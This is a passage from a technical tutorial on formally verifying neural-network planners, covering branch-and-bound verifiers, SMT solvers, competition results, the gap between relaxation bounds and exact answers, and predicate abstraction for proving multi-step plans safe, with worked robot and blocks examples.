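| above −0.2, up to 0 | clockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | 2 |
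| above 0, up to 0.2 | clockwise | clockwise | anticlockwise | 2 |
| above 0.2 | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | 0 |

So V* is 2 over [−1, 1] and 0 over [0.3, 1], where only the last row occurs. Seven robots with scores of the same form would have 128 combinations, but the planner could reach at most 8 of them.

Branch and bound avoids the enumeration. The plain LP bound is 3, reached when every decision equals one half. Suppose the solver fixes robot 2 as clockwise, a₂ = 1. The disagreements with robot 2 are then 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₃, and the disagreement between robots 1 and 3 is a₁ + a₃ − 2w₁₃. The three add up to 2 − 2w₁₃, which is at most 2. The anticlockwise case has the same bound, so one split is enough to lower the overall bound from 3 to 2.

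With more robots, the solver has to fix more of them before the LP bound reaches the true maximum. For seven robots, the bound starts at 21 and falls to 18, 16, 14, 13 and finally 12, the true maximum, as the solver fixes five robots one at a time. This creates up to 32 cases. The calculation uses only the rules, and information about the planner's scores would rule out many of the cases earlier.

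### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

A general MILP solver solves an LP for every case. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, usually runs the faster backward pass instead.

The β in its name refers to multipliers that bring the splits into the bound. Take the corridor planner with constants of −0.03, in the case where robot A arrives first, so that h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Robot B's score is then −3t − 0.03, where t is the arrival gap. If the backward pass still lets t range from −5 to 5, its upper bound is 14.97. But t is at least 0 in this case, so adding βt can't lower the value for any β ≥ 0. With β = 3,

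score B ≤ −3t − 0.03 + 3t = −0.03,

which proves that B waits. (Here it would be just as easy to shrink the range of t. In a deeper layer, "this unit is on" is a condition on many inputs together, and a range for each input can't express it.) Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can tune the multipliers along with the slopes.

The tool can split on the inputs instead of the ReLU units, which often works well when there are few inputs. In their description of the tool for the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team also report a new step that removes parts of a case where no violation is possible. This step reduced total running time by over 50% on one set of control problems. For small networks, the tool can pass the whole problem to a MILP solver, along with the bounds it has already tightened on the hidden units.

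### SMT solvers

An SMT solver is designed for yes-or-no questions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one that handles linear constraints together with piecewise linear ones such as ReLU.

Suppose we want to know whether the score in Example A can be 2.5 or more. Marabou first relaxes the ReLU units and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. One solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.25. Each ReLU should output 1 at this input, so each is wrong by 0.25 and the total error is 0.5. Marabou tries to reduce the total error to 0, which would give a real counterexample. It can't do so here, because real scores never exceed 2, so the total error is always at least 0.5. Marabou then splits on the unit it estimates has the largest effect on the error.

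Marabou can also write its proof down as a tree, in which each final case has a combination of constraints that contradicts the question. For Example A, there are three final cases:

- first unit off: t ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2
- both units on: t = 2x₁ ≤ 2
- first on, second off: t = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2

Each of these contradicts t ≥ 2.5. A separate program can check the tree without repeating the search. In the 2024 version of Marabou, proof production worked with only some features, and not with the parallel mode. The competition did not require such proofs in 2025, although Kaulen and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

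NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, also uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of on and off units leads to a contradiction, the solver records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In the corridor planner with constants of −0.03, the two hidden units can be on together only at t = 0, where both robots wait, so the solver can record that no violation has both units on. If these two units were part of a larger network, this fact would remove a quarter of the on/off patterns.

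Marabou has been applied to Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster and is close to a discrete planner. The rule was that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Wu and colleagues report that the rule held for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but that Marabou found violations for some. The proofs cover the original, unsimplified Decima network, but each applies to only one job profile.

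Marabou can also hand a problem to a MILP solver, because the two approaches tend to do well on different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds more broadly that the best verifiers complement one another, and that in the 2022 competition two strong tools each solved many problems that the other could not. Someone with a difficult planner should probably try more than one verifier.

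### Networks with binary weights

The usual encoding becomes simpler for a binarised network whose weights are all +1 or −1. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, write a unit with sum z and output s as

lc ≤ z ≤ u(1 − c), s = 1 − 2c,

where c is 0 or 1. With c = 0, z is at least 0 and s = 1. With c = 1, z is at most 0 and s = −1. The limits need no separate calculation: a sum of 100 terms that are each +1 or −1 lies between −100 and 100.

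They compared binarised digit classifiers with ordinary ones, which they checked with a different verifier.

| Largest change per pixel | network | average time | images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | binarised | 0.22 s | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | ordinary | 5.47 s | 94.3% |
| 0.3 | binarised | 0.19 s | 61.8% |
| 0.3 | ordinary | 7.12 s | 80.7% |

The binarised networks were much faster to check, but they were also less robust and slightly less accurate (95.6% compared with 98.2%). The same trade-off appeared in a similar comparison on an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with several inputs held fixed. The check proved the property for the ordinary network in 41 seconds, but found a violation in a binarised network in 2.4 seconds. It proved the property in 5.7 seconds for a binarised version that also stored each input in 8 bits. The speed-up therefore comes partly from comparing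 different networks, and a designer would need to check whether a binarised planner still does its job.

If the inputs are binary too, the whole planner is a logical formula, and a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, can search for a violation. For example, a unit that computes the sign of s₁ + s₂ − s₃ outputs +1 when at least two of "s₁", "s₂" and "not s₃" are true. As clauses, this is

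(s₁ or s₂) and (s₁ or not s₃) and (s₂ or not s₃).

Binary safety constraints are easy to add because they are already logical conditions on yes-or-no variables. However, requiring binary inputs is a severe restriction, because a planner that reads distances or demand forecasts would first have to convert these real-valued inputs to bits.

Large networks are also hard to verify when their weights are binary. The 2025 competition included 45 problems on binarised traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and allowed 480 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of them and did not settle the other two.

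### Results from the 2025 competition

Seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones. The designers of each benchmark set the time limit per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of those problems, all on small text classifiers. Without it, the share is 92%.

| Benchmark | parameters | time limit | proved | counterexample found | unsolved |
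|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The table shows results for α,β-CROWN. The two image benchmarks exclude problems that a simple bound could already prove, so the unsolved share would be smaller on a random sample of images.

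ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to a discrete planner. Each of its 45 networks selects one of five turn advisories. With 300 ReLU units, a network has about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns, far too many to check one at a time. Early runs on its verification problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

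Another benchmark consists of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks much as in the hardness proof. Three tools solved all 100 problems, while another solved only 18. The result shows that a problem from an NP-hard family can be routine to solve at a moderate size. This doesn't contradict the theory, since these formulas are small by the standards of modern SAT solvers.

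The benchmark closest to V* comes from power systems. Its networks predict how to run a grid, and the verifier checks whether the worst violation of a physical constraint, such as the limit on a power line, stays within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of the 69 problems, on networks with up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. But the networks output continuous quantities such as voltages, so these problems don't include the on/off decisions that make scheduling rules hard to check.

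## How far the tractable bounds lie from the exact answer

Exact search can take exponential time, so for a large planner the operator may have only an upper bound from a relaxation. The two small planners show how far such a bound can exceed the exact answer. In Example A, the score is t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the planner takes an unsafe action when t exceeds a threshold. In Example B, three robots travel on a loop, and we count the pairs that travel in opposite directions.

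| Method | A: bound on the score | ratio to exact | B: bound on the violation | ratio to exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| plain LP | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| SDP | 2.414 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| exact search | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### From an error in the score to a false violation

In Example B, rounding down removes both errors, but it stops working when errors add up. Ten separate copies of the loop, each with its own input, have a worst case of 20 and an SDP bound of 22.5. The total is always even, so the bound rounds down to 22, which is too high by 2.

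Now set the threshold in Example A to 2.2. No real score exceeds 2, so the planner never takes the unsafe action and V* = 0. But the intervals, the LP and the SDP all allow scores above 2.2, so each of them gives an upper bound of 1 on the violation. Of the four methods in the table, only exact search certifies the planner. (The SDP with the extra product constraints, which gives 2.16, would also do it.)

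The SDP's error of 0.414 in the score produces a false violation exactly when the threshold is at least 2 and less than 2.414. The false violation is always 1, however small the error in the score. A planner with 50 independent copies of Example A, each with a threshold of 2.2, would have V* = 0 and an SDP bound of 50.

### Ratio theorems for the rules alone

The SDP's error has proven limits when every combination of decisions is possible. The best-known limit comes from a 1995 theorem by Goemans and Williamson about max-cut. It applies when the violation function is a weighted sum of broken rules, each requiring two decisions to agree or to differ, and no weight is negative. Some plan then has a violation of at least 0.878 times the SDP bound.

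The proof turns the SDP's arrows back into a plan by drawing a random line through the origin and assigning +1 to the arrows on one side and −1 to those on the other. (In more than two dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, so the method is called hyperplane rounding.) The line separates two arrows exactly when it passes through the angle between them, so arrows θ degrees apart get opposite signs with probability θ/180. In the SDP, they count as (1 − cos θ)/2 of a disagreement.

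| Angle between two arrows | SDP's count | probability of opposite signs | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each pair, the random plan's expected violation is at least 0.878 times the pair's term in the SDP bound. No weight is negative, so the same factor holds for the sum over all pairs. At least one plan must be as bad as the average, so the exact worst case is also at least 0.878 times the SDP bound. For a "must differ" rule, the same argument works with one of the two vectors reversed.

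In Example B, the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the expected violation is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the exact maximum. The ratio of 2 to 2.25 is 0.889, close to the lowest the theorem allows.

Goemans and Williamson also prove a factor of 0.796 for violations that are products of two decisions or their opposites, such as a₁a₂ for "not both" and a₁(1 − a₂) for "if the first, then the second". Any rule on two decisions is a sum of such products, so the factor holds for every violation function built from pairwise rules with nonnegative weights. Rules on three or more decisions, such as the generator's minimum running time, require separate theorems with weaker factors.

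Nesterov's theorem guarantees a share of 2/π, or about 0.637, for quadratic forms sᵀQs in which Q is positive semidefinite, so that the form is a sum of squares. The theorem covers the penalty for "exactly k", which is the squared difference between the number of active decisions and k, once an extra variable fixed at 1 absorbs the constant. The proof uses the same random hyperplane. The expected product of two signs is (2/π) arcsin(x), where x is the dot product of their arrows. The power series of arcsin begins with x and has no negative coefficients, and raising each entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to a positive integer power leaves the matrix positive semidefinite. Replacing every x by arcsin(x) therefore can't lower the value of a sum-of-squares form, so rounding keeps, on average, at least 2/π of the relaxation's value.

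Grothendieck's inequality allows coefficients of either sign, but the decisions must fall into two groups, and every term must multiply one decision from each. Suppose the directions of two robots are s₁ and s₂, the settings of two gates are g₁ and g₂, and the form is

s₁g₁ + s₁g₂ + s₂g₁ − s₂g₂ = s₁(g₁ + g₂) + s₂(g₁ − g₂).

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the maximum is 2. The SDP allows s₁ and s₂ to be perpendicular, with g₁ and g₂ at 45 degrees to them, so each of the four terms contributes 0.707 and the total is 2.83. The SDP bound is therefore 1.41 times the exact maximum. For larger forms of this type the ratio can be higher, but never above about 1.78.

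For a general quadratic form with mixed signs and no constant term, the ratio can grow logarithmically with the number of decisions, but no faster. A violation function that subtracts credits for good behaviour might have this form, but one made of pairwise rules with nonnegative weights never does.

| Violation function | SDP bound divided by the true maximum |
|---|---|
| "agree" and "differ" rules, nonnegative weights | at most 1.14 |
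| any pairwise rules, nonnegative weights | at most 1.26 |
| sum of squares | at most 1.57 |
| two groups, any signs | at most 1.78 |
| general quadratic, no constant | grows at most like log n |

### Why better factors are unlikely

Håstad proved that approximating max-cut to within a factor better than 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard, which left a gap between 0.878 and 0.941. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell closed this gap in the 2000s by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which each equation links two variables and the value of either determines the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems where almost none can. If this is true, no polynomial-time method beats 0.878 on every max-cut problem, and the factors for sums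 of squares and for two groups are also optimal.

The conjecture is unproven. It concerns the worst problem of each type, so the gap for a particular set of rules may be much smaller. With seven robots on the loop, for instance, the SDP bound is 12.25 and the true maximum is 12.

### When the network restricts the plans

These theorems compare the SDP bound with the worst possible plan, which a planner may never produce. In Example B, over inputs from 0.3 to 1, every robot goes clockwise and V* = 0, but the SDP for the rules alone still gives a bound of 2.25. Adding the network's constraints to the SDP can lower the bound, but then the proof no longer works, because the random line may produce a plan that the network never outputs.

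Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always give a bound between V* and C times V*, for any fixed C, however large. Such a bound would be 0 whenever V* was 0, and at least 1 whenever the planner could break a rule of weight 1. The method could therefore decide whether a ReLU planner can ever break a rule, which is an NP-complete problem.

An approximation factor is also little help in proving that V* = 0 when every plan is possible. It guarantees that the SDP bound is 0 whenever V* is 0, but in this case V* is 0 only if no plan can break a rule, which can be checked without an SDP.

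The theorems are more useful when an operator tolerates some violations. Suppose the limit is 100 and the rules only require pairs of variables to agree or differ. An SDP bound of 114 then proves that some plan exceeds the limit, because the true maximum is at least 0.878 × 114, which is slightly more than 100. The operator still has to check whether the planner ever chooses such a plan. If all the rules are "not both" constraints, the bound adds no information, because switching everything on violates them all.

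### The convex barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of the gap for networks. It showed that a large family of fast verifiers, some based on linear constraints and others on dual problems, all solve versions of one relaxation, which treats each nonlinear unit separately. For ReLU units, the best relaxation of this kind is the triangle. No choice of slopes or multipliers can improve on it, so every method in the family gives a bound of at least 3 for Example A. The result also covers the step function, so it applies to the final threshold of a discrete planner.

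They then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best possible bound in this family for digit and image classifiers. For each image, the smallest harmful input change that a direct search could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the relaxation could certify as harmless. The true limit lies between the two, so part of that gap may come from the search rather than the relaxation. Even so, the best bound was only slightly better than one from a much faster method, so further tuning within the family would gain little.

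*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past this barrier while still treating one unit at a time. Its relaxation uses the unit's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum, as did the inequalities that gave the exact bound of 2 for Example A without branching.

### Relaxing many units together

Relaxing several units jointly is more powerful, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) examines whether it can close the gap. The paper considers the strongest version, which computes the convex hull of each layer, the smallest convex set containing all the layer's possible input-output pairs. This gives the exact answer for a network with one hidden layer, such as Example A, but for deeper networks the gap can be arbitrarily large.

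A planner adapted from their proof shows why. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer that computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The next layer computes the score

t = 0.5 − 2|u₁ − 1| − 2|u₂ − 0.5|,

with each absolute value built from two ReLU units. The highest real score is −0.5, reached for example at (1, 0), so a planner that acts when t is above 0 never acts. But the convex hull of the path also contains (1, 0.5), halfway along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The score there is 0.5. The relaxation of the second layer can't exclude this point, because it receives only the hull. Multiplying the score by 100 increases the error from 1 to 100.

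Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem either. For any relaxation that covers a fixed share of the layers at a time, say 90%, Mao and colleagues insert enough idle layers between the two halves of the network that no group of layers relaxed together spans both. The idle layers copy their inputs, so the planner's behaviour is unchanged, but the error returns. Mao and colleagues also show that the relative error, the width of the computed output range divided by the width of the real one, can be arbitrarily large. They formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

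Their theorem models a relaxation as linear constraints on windows of adjacent layers, so it does not directly cover an SDP with a single matrix for the whole network. But because the problem is NP-hard, SDPs of polynomial size can't be exact on every network unless P = NP.

Joint relaxations still have an advantage inside branch and bound. For example, a network can compute the larger of two scores between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the larger score can't exceed 1. Adding the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂ lowers the bound to exactly 1. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds.

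If the network takes the maximum of d scores one after another, branch and bound with a standard single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) cases to obtain exact bounds, or about 537 million for 30 scores. The joint relaxation needs only one. This matters for planners that choose the action with the highest score, although a verifier can often avoid the maximum by comparing two scores at a time. Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work, but Shmuel and Katz solved 49% more queries using joint constraints on a few units, which suggests that some of the advantage carries over to practice.

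### When the SDP is exact

Ratio theorems bound the SDP's error over a class of problems. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) instead looks for conditions under which the SDP is exact. The problem is to find the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For a planner, this could be the smallest sensor error that produces a given set of unsafe scores. The SDP gives a lower bound on the size of that change.

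Zhang gives the exact condition under which the SDP is exact for one ReLU unit. In an example where the input is −1 and the target output is 1, the output must come within ρ of the target. If ρ = 0.4, the output must reach 0.6, so the input must rise by 1.6, and the SDP also gives 1.6. If ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2, so the input must rise by 1.2, but the SDP gives about 1.04. In this example, the SDP is loose for ρ between 0.5 and 1 and exact otherwise.

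With one hidden layer, the SDP is again exact if ρ is small enough and the weights and starting point meet some conditions. With more layers, it is usually loose. Zhang tested this on the first layers of a convolutional digit classifier, with 1,000 problems for each setting. The SDP was exact in up to 100% of problems for one layer and in none for two or more.

The bounds are loose partly because the gap can depend on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. For example, applying a ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but the SDP for two units can be looser than the SDP for one. Mao and colleagues' idle layers have a similar effect on linear relaxations.

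Example A has only one hidden layer, but its SDP bound is still loose. This doesn't contradict Zhang's theorem, which is about reaching a target output, because Example A maximises a score over a box. Zhang also tested the case where the output only has to cross a linear boundary, as when comparing two scores, and found the SDP generally loose.

### Splitting the input region

Dividing the inputs into parts and bounding each part separately can close the gap, but the choice of cut matters. For a network with one hidden layer, Anderson and colleagues estimate how much each ReLU unit contributes to the LP's error. If the unit's input lies between l and u, and its output has positive weight c in the score, the estimate is

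c · u|l| / (u + |l|).

Their rule is to cut where the unit with the largest estimate switches on, which removes that unit's error on both sides of the cut. On a small iris classifier with one hidden layer, the plain LP certified none of the 10 test inputs, while the LP with one such cut certified all 10. Cutting at the unit with the smallest estimate gave the same bounds as not cutting.

In Example A, both units have an estimate of 1. Their sum, 2, is an upper limit on the error, which is actually 1.

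For the SDP, they recommend halving the range of the input with the largest limit in absolute value. The two inputs in Example A tie under this rule, but the SDP's solution shows which one to halve, because it fixes x₁ at 1 and makes x₂ a random mix of −1 and 1. Cutting at x₁ = 0 leaves the bound at 2.414, because the same solution still fits in the half where x₁ is positive. Cutting at x₂ = 0 rules out the mix and lowers the bound to about 2.19, which is enough to certify the planner with a threshold of 2.2.

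### Measured gaps

Anderson and colleagues also measured how the bounds change with depth, using randomly weighted networks with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 10 units per hidden layer. Smaller bounds are better.

| Hidden layers | LP | LP, two parts | SDP | SDP, two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 2.42 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 34.36 |
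| 6 | 326,744 | 326,743 | 3,245 | 3,051 |

Their results don't include the true maxima, but these can't exceed the values in the last column. The LP bound for six layers is therefore too high by at least 323,000. The LP bound was about 2 times the SDP bound with one layer and about 100 times with six. On two-layer networks of the same random type, this ratio stayed between about 5 and 8 as the number of inputs increased from 5 to 100. From three layers on, a single cut no longer improved the LP bound but still improved the SDP bound by 5% to 11%. Each row is one random network, and trained networks may behave differently.

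More recent tests on trained networks usually report how many images a method certifies. Images that the method cannot certify and a direct search cannot break are undecided, and their share is a measure of the gap. The SDP-CROWN experiments of 2025 give these shares.

| Classifier | Method | certified | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 65,000 hidden units | α-CROWN | 2.5% | 70% |
| | with branching and cuts | 6% | 66.5% |
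| | SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 9% |
| small digit classifier | SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 21.5% |
| | bound propagation with cuts | 41% | 13% |
| | low-rank SDP | 53% | 1% |

These tests used ball-shaped input regions, which favour SDP methods. An image may be undecided because the bound is loose or because the search missed a harmful change.

An exact solver removes this ambiguity for the images it settles. The 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues used networks with yes-or-no hidden units. With changes of half a grey level, the LP missed about two thirds of the provably safe cases and the SDP missed more than a third. With changes of a quarter of a grey level, the LP missed 12 of 95 and the SDP missed 4. All of these networks are image classifiers, so the figures are at best a rough guide to planners.

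### Loose bound or real violation?

Zhang notes that when a relaxation fails to certify a planner, the cause may be a loose bound or an undiscovered flaw in the planner. The relaxation's solution is the best place to start looking, because it includes an input to test.

In Example A, running the planner on the LP's solution gives a real score of 2. This proves a violation if the threshold is 1.5, but is inconclusive if the threshold is 2.2, because other inputs might still break the rule.

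Next, check whether the solution describes something the planner can actually do. For an LP, this means that every ReLU output equals max(z, 0) and every decision is 0 or 1. For an SDP, the matrix should have rank one. Since solvers return approximate numbers, Zhang counts a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest. A solution that passes is a real worst case, so the bound is exact and a value above the limit is a real violation. (A score exactly at its threshold needs the usual check by running the planner.)

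When a solution fails the check, the units or inputs with the largest mismatch are good candidates for a split, as x₂ was in Example A. They also suggest starting points for a gradient search, such as (1, −1) and (1, 1) from the SDP's mix of −1 and 1 for x₂.

The next step is to repeat the splitting and searching. If the upper bound drops to the permitted level, the first failure to certify was due to a loose bound. If the search finds an input whose violation exceeds that level, the violation is real. If time runs out first, the result to report is "undecided", along with the highest violation found and the lowest valid upper bound.

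## Proving that no plan reaches an unsafe state

The certificates described so far cover one decision at a time. But a series of actions that each look harmless can end in a state where a violation is unavoidable, as when a robot brakes too late. A guarantee for a whole plan has to cover the planner and its environment together.

Suppose a robot clears a tower of four blocks. The action "unstack" moves a block from the tower to a table, and "store" moves a block from the table to a shelf. With h blocks on the tower and t on the table, the planner gives "unstack" the score h − 0.5 and "store" the score t, and picks the action with the higher score. The table has room for two blocks, so every state with t ≥ 3 is unsafe. A move can fail, which leaves the state unchanged.

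If every move succeeds, the pair (h, t) goes through

(4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0)

and the plan ends. The table never holds more than two blocks. Failed moves make the plan longer but add no new states.

A state is reachable if the planner's actions can lead to it from a start state under some possible outcome of each action. The planner is safe if no unsafe state is reachable. If a plan's violation is 1 when it reaches an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the planner is safe exactly when V* = 0. To allow at most five violations in a plan, for example, the modeller can add a violation counter to the state and call a state unsafe when the counter reaches six.

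### Unrolling the network

Bounded model checking uses a solver to determine whether any plan of at most L steps reaches an unsafe state. The encoding contains one copy of the state for each moment, the environment's rules linking each state to the next, and one copy of the network for each decision. Any solution the solver finds is a complete plan that ends in a violation.

Checking a whole plan takes a lot of computation because the problem contains a copy of the network for each step. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 ReLU units, so a ten-step plan involves 1,280 units and up to 2¹²⁸⁰ on/off patterns in a single problem. Checking the ten decisions separately would give ten problems with at most 2¹²⁸ patterns each.

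Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, measured how many steps a simple version of the method could check in 12 hours. They tested it on planners for a racing game, a blocks world, a sliding-tile puzzle and a delivery truck. With 16 units in each of two hidden layers, the solver checked between 2 and 12 steps, depending on the problem, and with 64 units it checked between 0 and 7. The method also found short violations, such as a three-step crash in the racing game, which took between 37 seconds and five minutes to find.

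If the solver finds no violation within L steps, the planner may still fail at step L + 1. In a finite state space, it is enough to check one step fewer than the number of states, because a shortest route to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. In the blocks example, h and t each range from 0 to 4, which makes 25 states, so 24 steps are enough. Realistic problems have far too many states for the solver to check that many steps. Listing the reachable states one by one has a similar limit. Vinzent and colleagues verified the racing planners this way in under a second each, but ran out of their 4 gigabytes of memory on every other problem.

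### Induction and invariants

Induction can prove safety for plans of any length. It requires proving two facts: every start state is safe, and every state that can follow a safe state under the planner is also safe. Proving the second requires only one copy of the network.

For the blocks planner, the first fact holds but the second does not. In the state (3, 2), the table holds two blocks, which is allowed. The planner scores "unstack" at 2.5 and "store" at 2, so it unstacks and puts a third block on the table. The state (3, 2) never occurs, because it requires five blocks and there are only four. But the second fact must hold for every safe state, reachable or not, so the proof fails even though the planner is safe.

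One remedy, k-induction, assumes that the last k states were all safe and then proves that the next one is. Here k = 3 is enough. The only way into (3, 2) from another safe state is to unstack at (4, 1), and no other state leads to (4, 1). The other troublesome state, (4, 2), has no safe predecessor except itself. So no chain of three different safe states leads to a violation. The states have to be different because repeated failed moves at (3, 2) could otherwise make the chain arbitrarily long. Bounded model checking covers the first three states. The proof needs three copies of the network, and a harder problem may need many more.

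The other remedy is a stronger claim. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the planner can break. "At most two blocks on the table" is not inductive, but

h + t ≤ 4 and t ≤ 2

is. If the planner unstacks, h is at least t + 1, so h + t is at least 2t + 1. Since h + t is at most 4, t is at most 1 before the move and at most 2 after it. Storing a block only lowers t. This proves the planner safe for any number of steps with one copy of the network, but someone first has to think of the condition h + t ≤ 4.

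### Policy predicate abstraction

Policy predicate abstraction searches for an invariant automatically. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the state, such as t ≥ 2. An abstract state assigns a truth value to each chosen predicate and represents all the concrete states that match those values. With the predicates t ≥ 1, t ≥ 2 and t ≥ 3, the blocks example has four abstract states: t = 0, t = 1, t = 2 and t ≥ 3.

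The tool adds a transition from one abstract state to another if the planner can make that move from at least one concrete state inside the first. Each possible transition is one solver query. For "unstack" from t = 2 to t ≥ 3, the query is whether there is a whole number h between 1 and 4 such that

t = 2, t + 1 ≥ 3 and h − 0.5 > t.

The last condition is the network's choice, and it appears once. The conditions can all be met, for example with h = 3, so the tool keeps the concrete state (3, 2) as the transition's witness.

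If no chain of transitions leads from an abstract start state to an unsafe one, the planner is safe for any number of steps. This conclusion is sound because every real plan has a matching chain. The concrete states inside the reached abstract states then form an inductive invariant.

Vinzent and colleagues found that a general SMT solver was too slow for these queries. They first let the whole-number variables take fractional values so they could use Marabou, the neural network solver that also settled single decisions. For the query above, Marabou might return h = 2.7. Their tool then splits the problem into h ≤ 2, which has no solution, and h ≥ 3, which gives the witness.

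In 2022 the researchers chose the predicates by hand, and their choice strongly affected the running time. With few predicates, each abstract state covers a large region of inputs, which makes the queries about the network hard. The number of abstract states grows very quickly as predicates are added, so the running time was lowest with an intermediate number. On some problems, the analysis was faster than computing an ordinary abstraction that ignores the planner and allows every action, because a fixed planner visits far fewer states.

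### One refinement step

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of predicates. Its tool starts with none, looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state, and checks whether the path is real. If the path is spurious, the tool adds predicates that help rule it out.

In the blocks example, the first few rounds produce t ≥ 3, t ≥ 2 and t ≥ 1 without involving the network. For instance, in the abstraction, a single "unstack" may lead to an unsafe state, but from (4, 0) it leads only to (3, 1).

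With all three predicates, the abstract path applies "unstack" three times, going from t = 0 to t ≥ 3. The environment's rules allow this because the robot could go from (4, 0) to (3, 1), (2, 2) and then (1, 3). So the tool runs the planner on each state along the way.

| state (h, t) | score of "unstack" | score of "store" | abstract path | planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | unstack | unstack |
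| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | unstack | unstack |
| (2, 2) | 1.5 | 2 | unstack | store |

The path is spurious because of the planner's choice at (2, 2). The abstraction allowed the last "unstack" only because of the witness (3, 2), which matches the same predicates.

Witness splitting adds a predicate for each variable that differs between the two states. Here only h differs, with a value of 2 in one state and 3 in the other, so the new predicate is h < 3. The tool also traces this condition back along the path. One "unstack" earlier it becomes h − 1 < 3, or h < 4, and two earlier it becomes h < 5, which is always true.

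The abstraction now distinguishes towers of four blocks, three blocks and at most two. The part reachable from (4, 0) is as follows, leaving out failed moves.

| tower | table | possible choices | next abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | unstack | tower 3, table 1 |
| 3 | 1 | unstack | tower at most 2, table 2 |
| at most 2 | 2 | store | tower at most 2, table 1 |
| at most 2 | 1 | unstack or store | tower at most 2, table 2 or 0 |
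| at most 2 | 0 | unstack | tower at most 2, table 1 |

None of the five abstract states has three blocks on the table, so the planner is safe. Together they contain 11 concrete states, nine of which are reachable. They form an invariant that differs from the handmade one but works equally well.

This took some luck, because if the solver had returned (4, 2) as the witness, the new predicate would have been h < 4. That would have left (3, 2) and (2, 2) in the same abstract state, and the tool would have needed another round. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests ways to place the split closer to the point where the planner's choice changes, and to split only on variables that affect that choice. This sometimes made the tool faster, but no version was best overall.

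### Why the loop ends

Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that were in the same abstract state. The variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the number of concrete states is finite. In the blocks example, the loop can run at most 24 times, after which each abstract state would contain a single concrete state and the abstraction would be exact.

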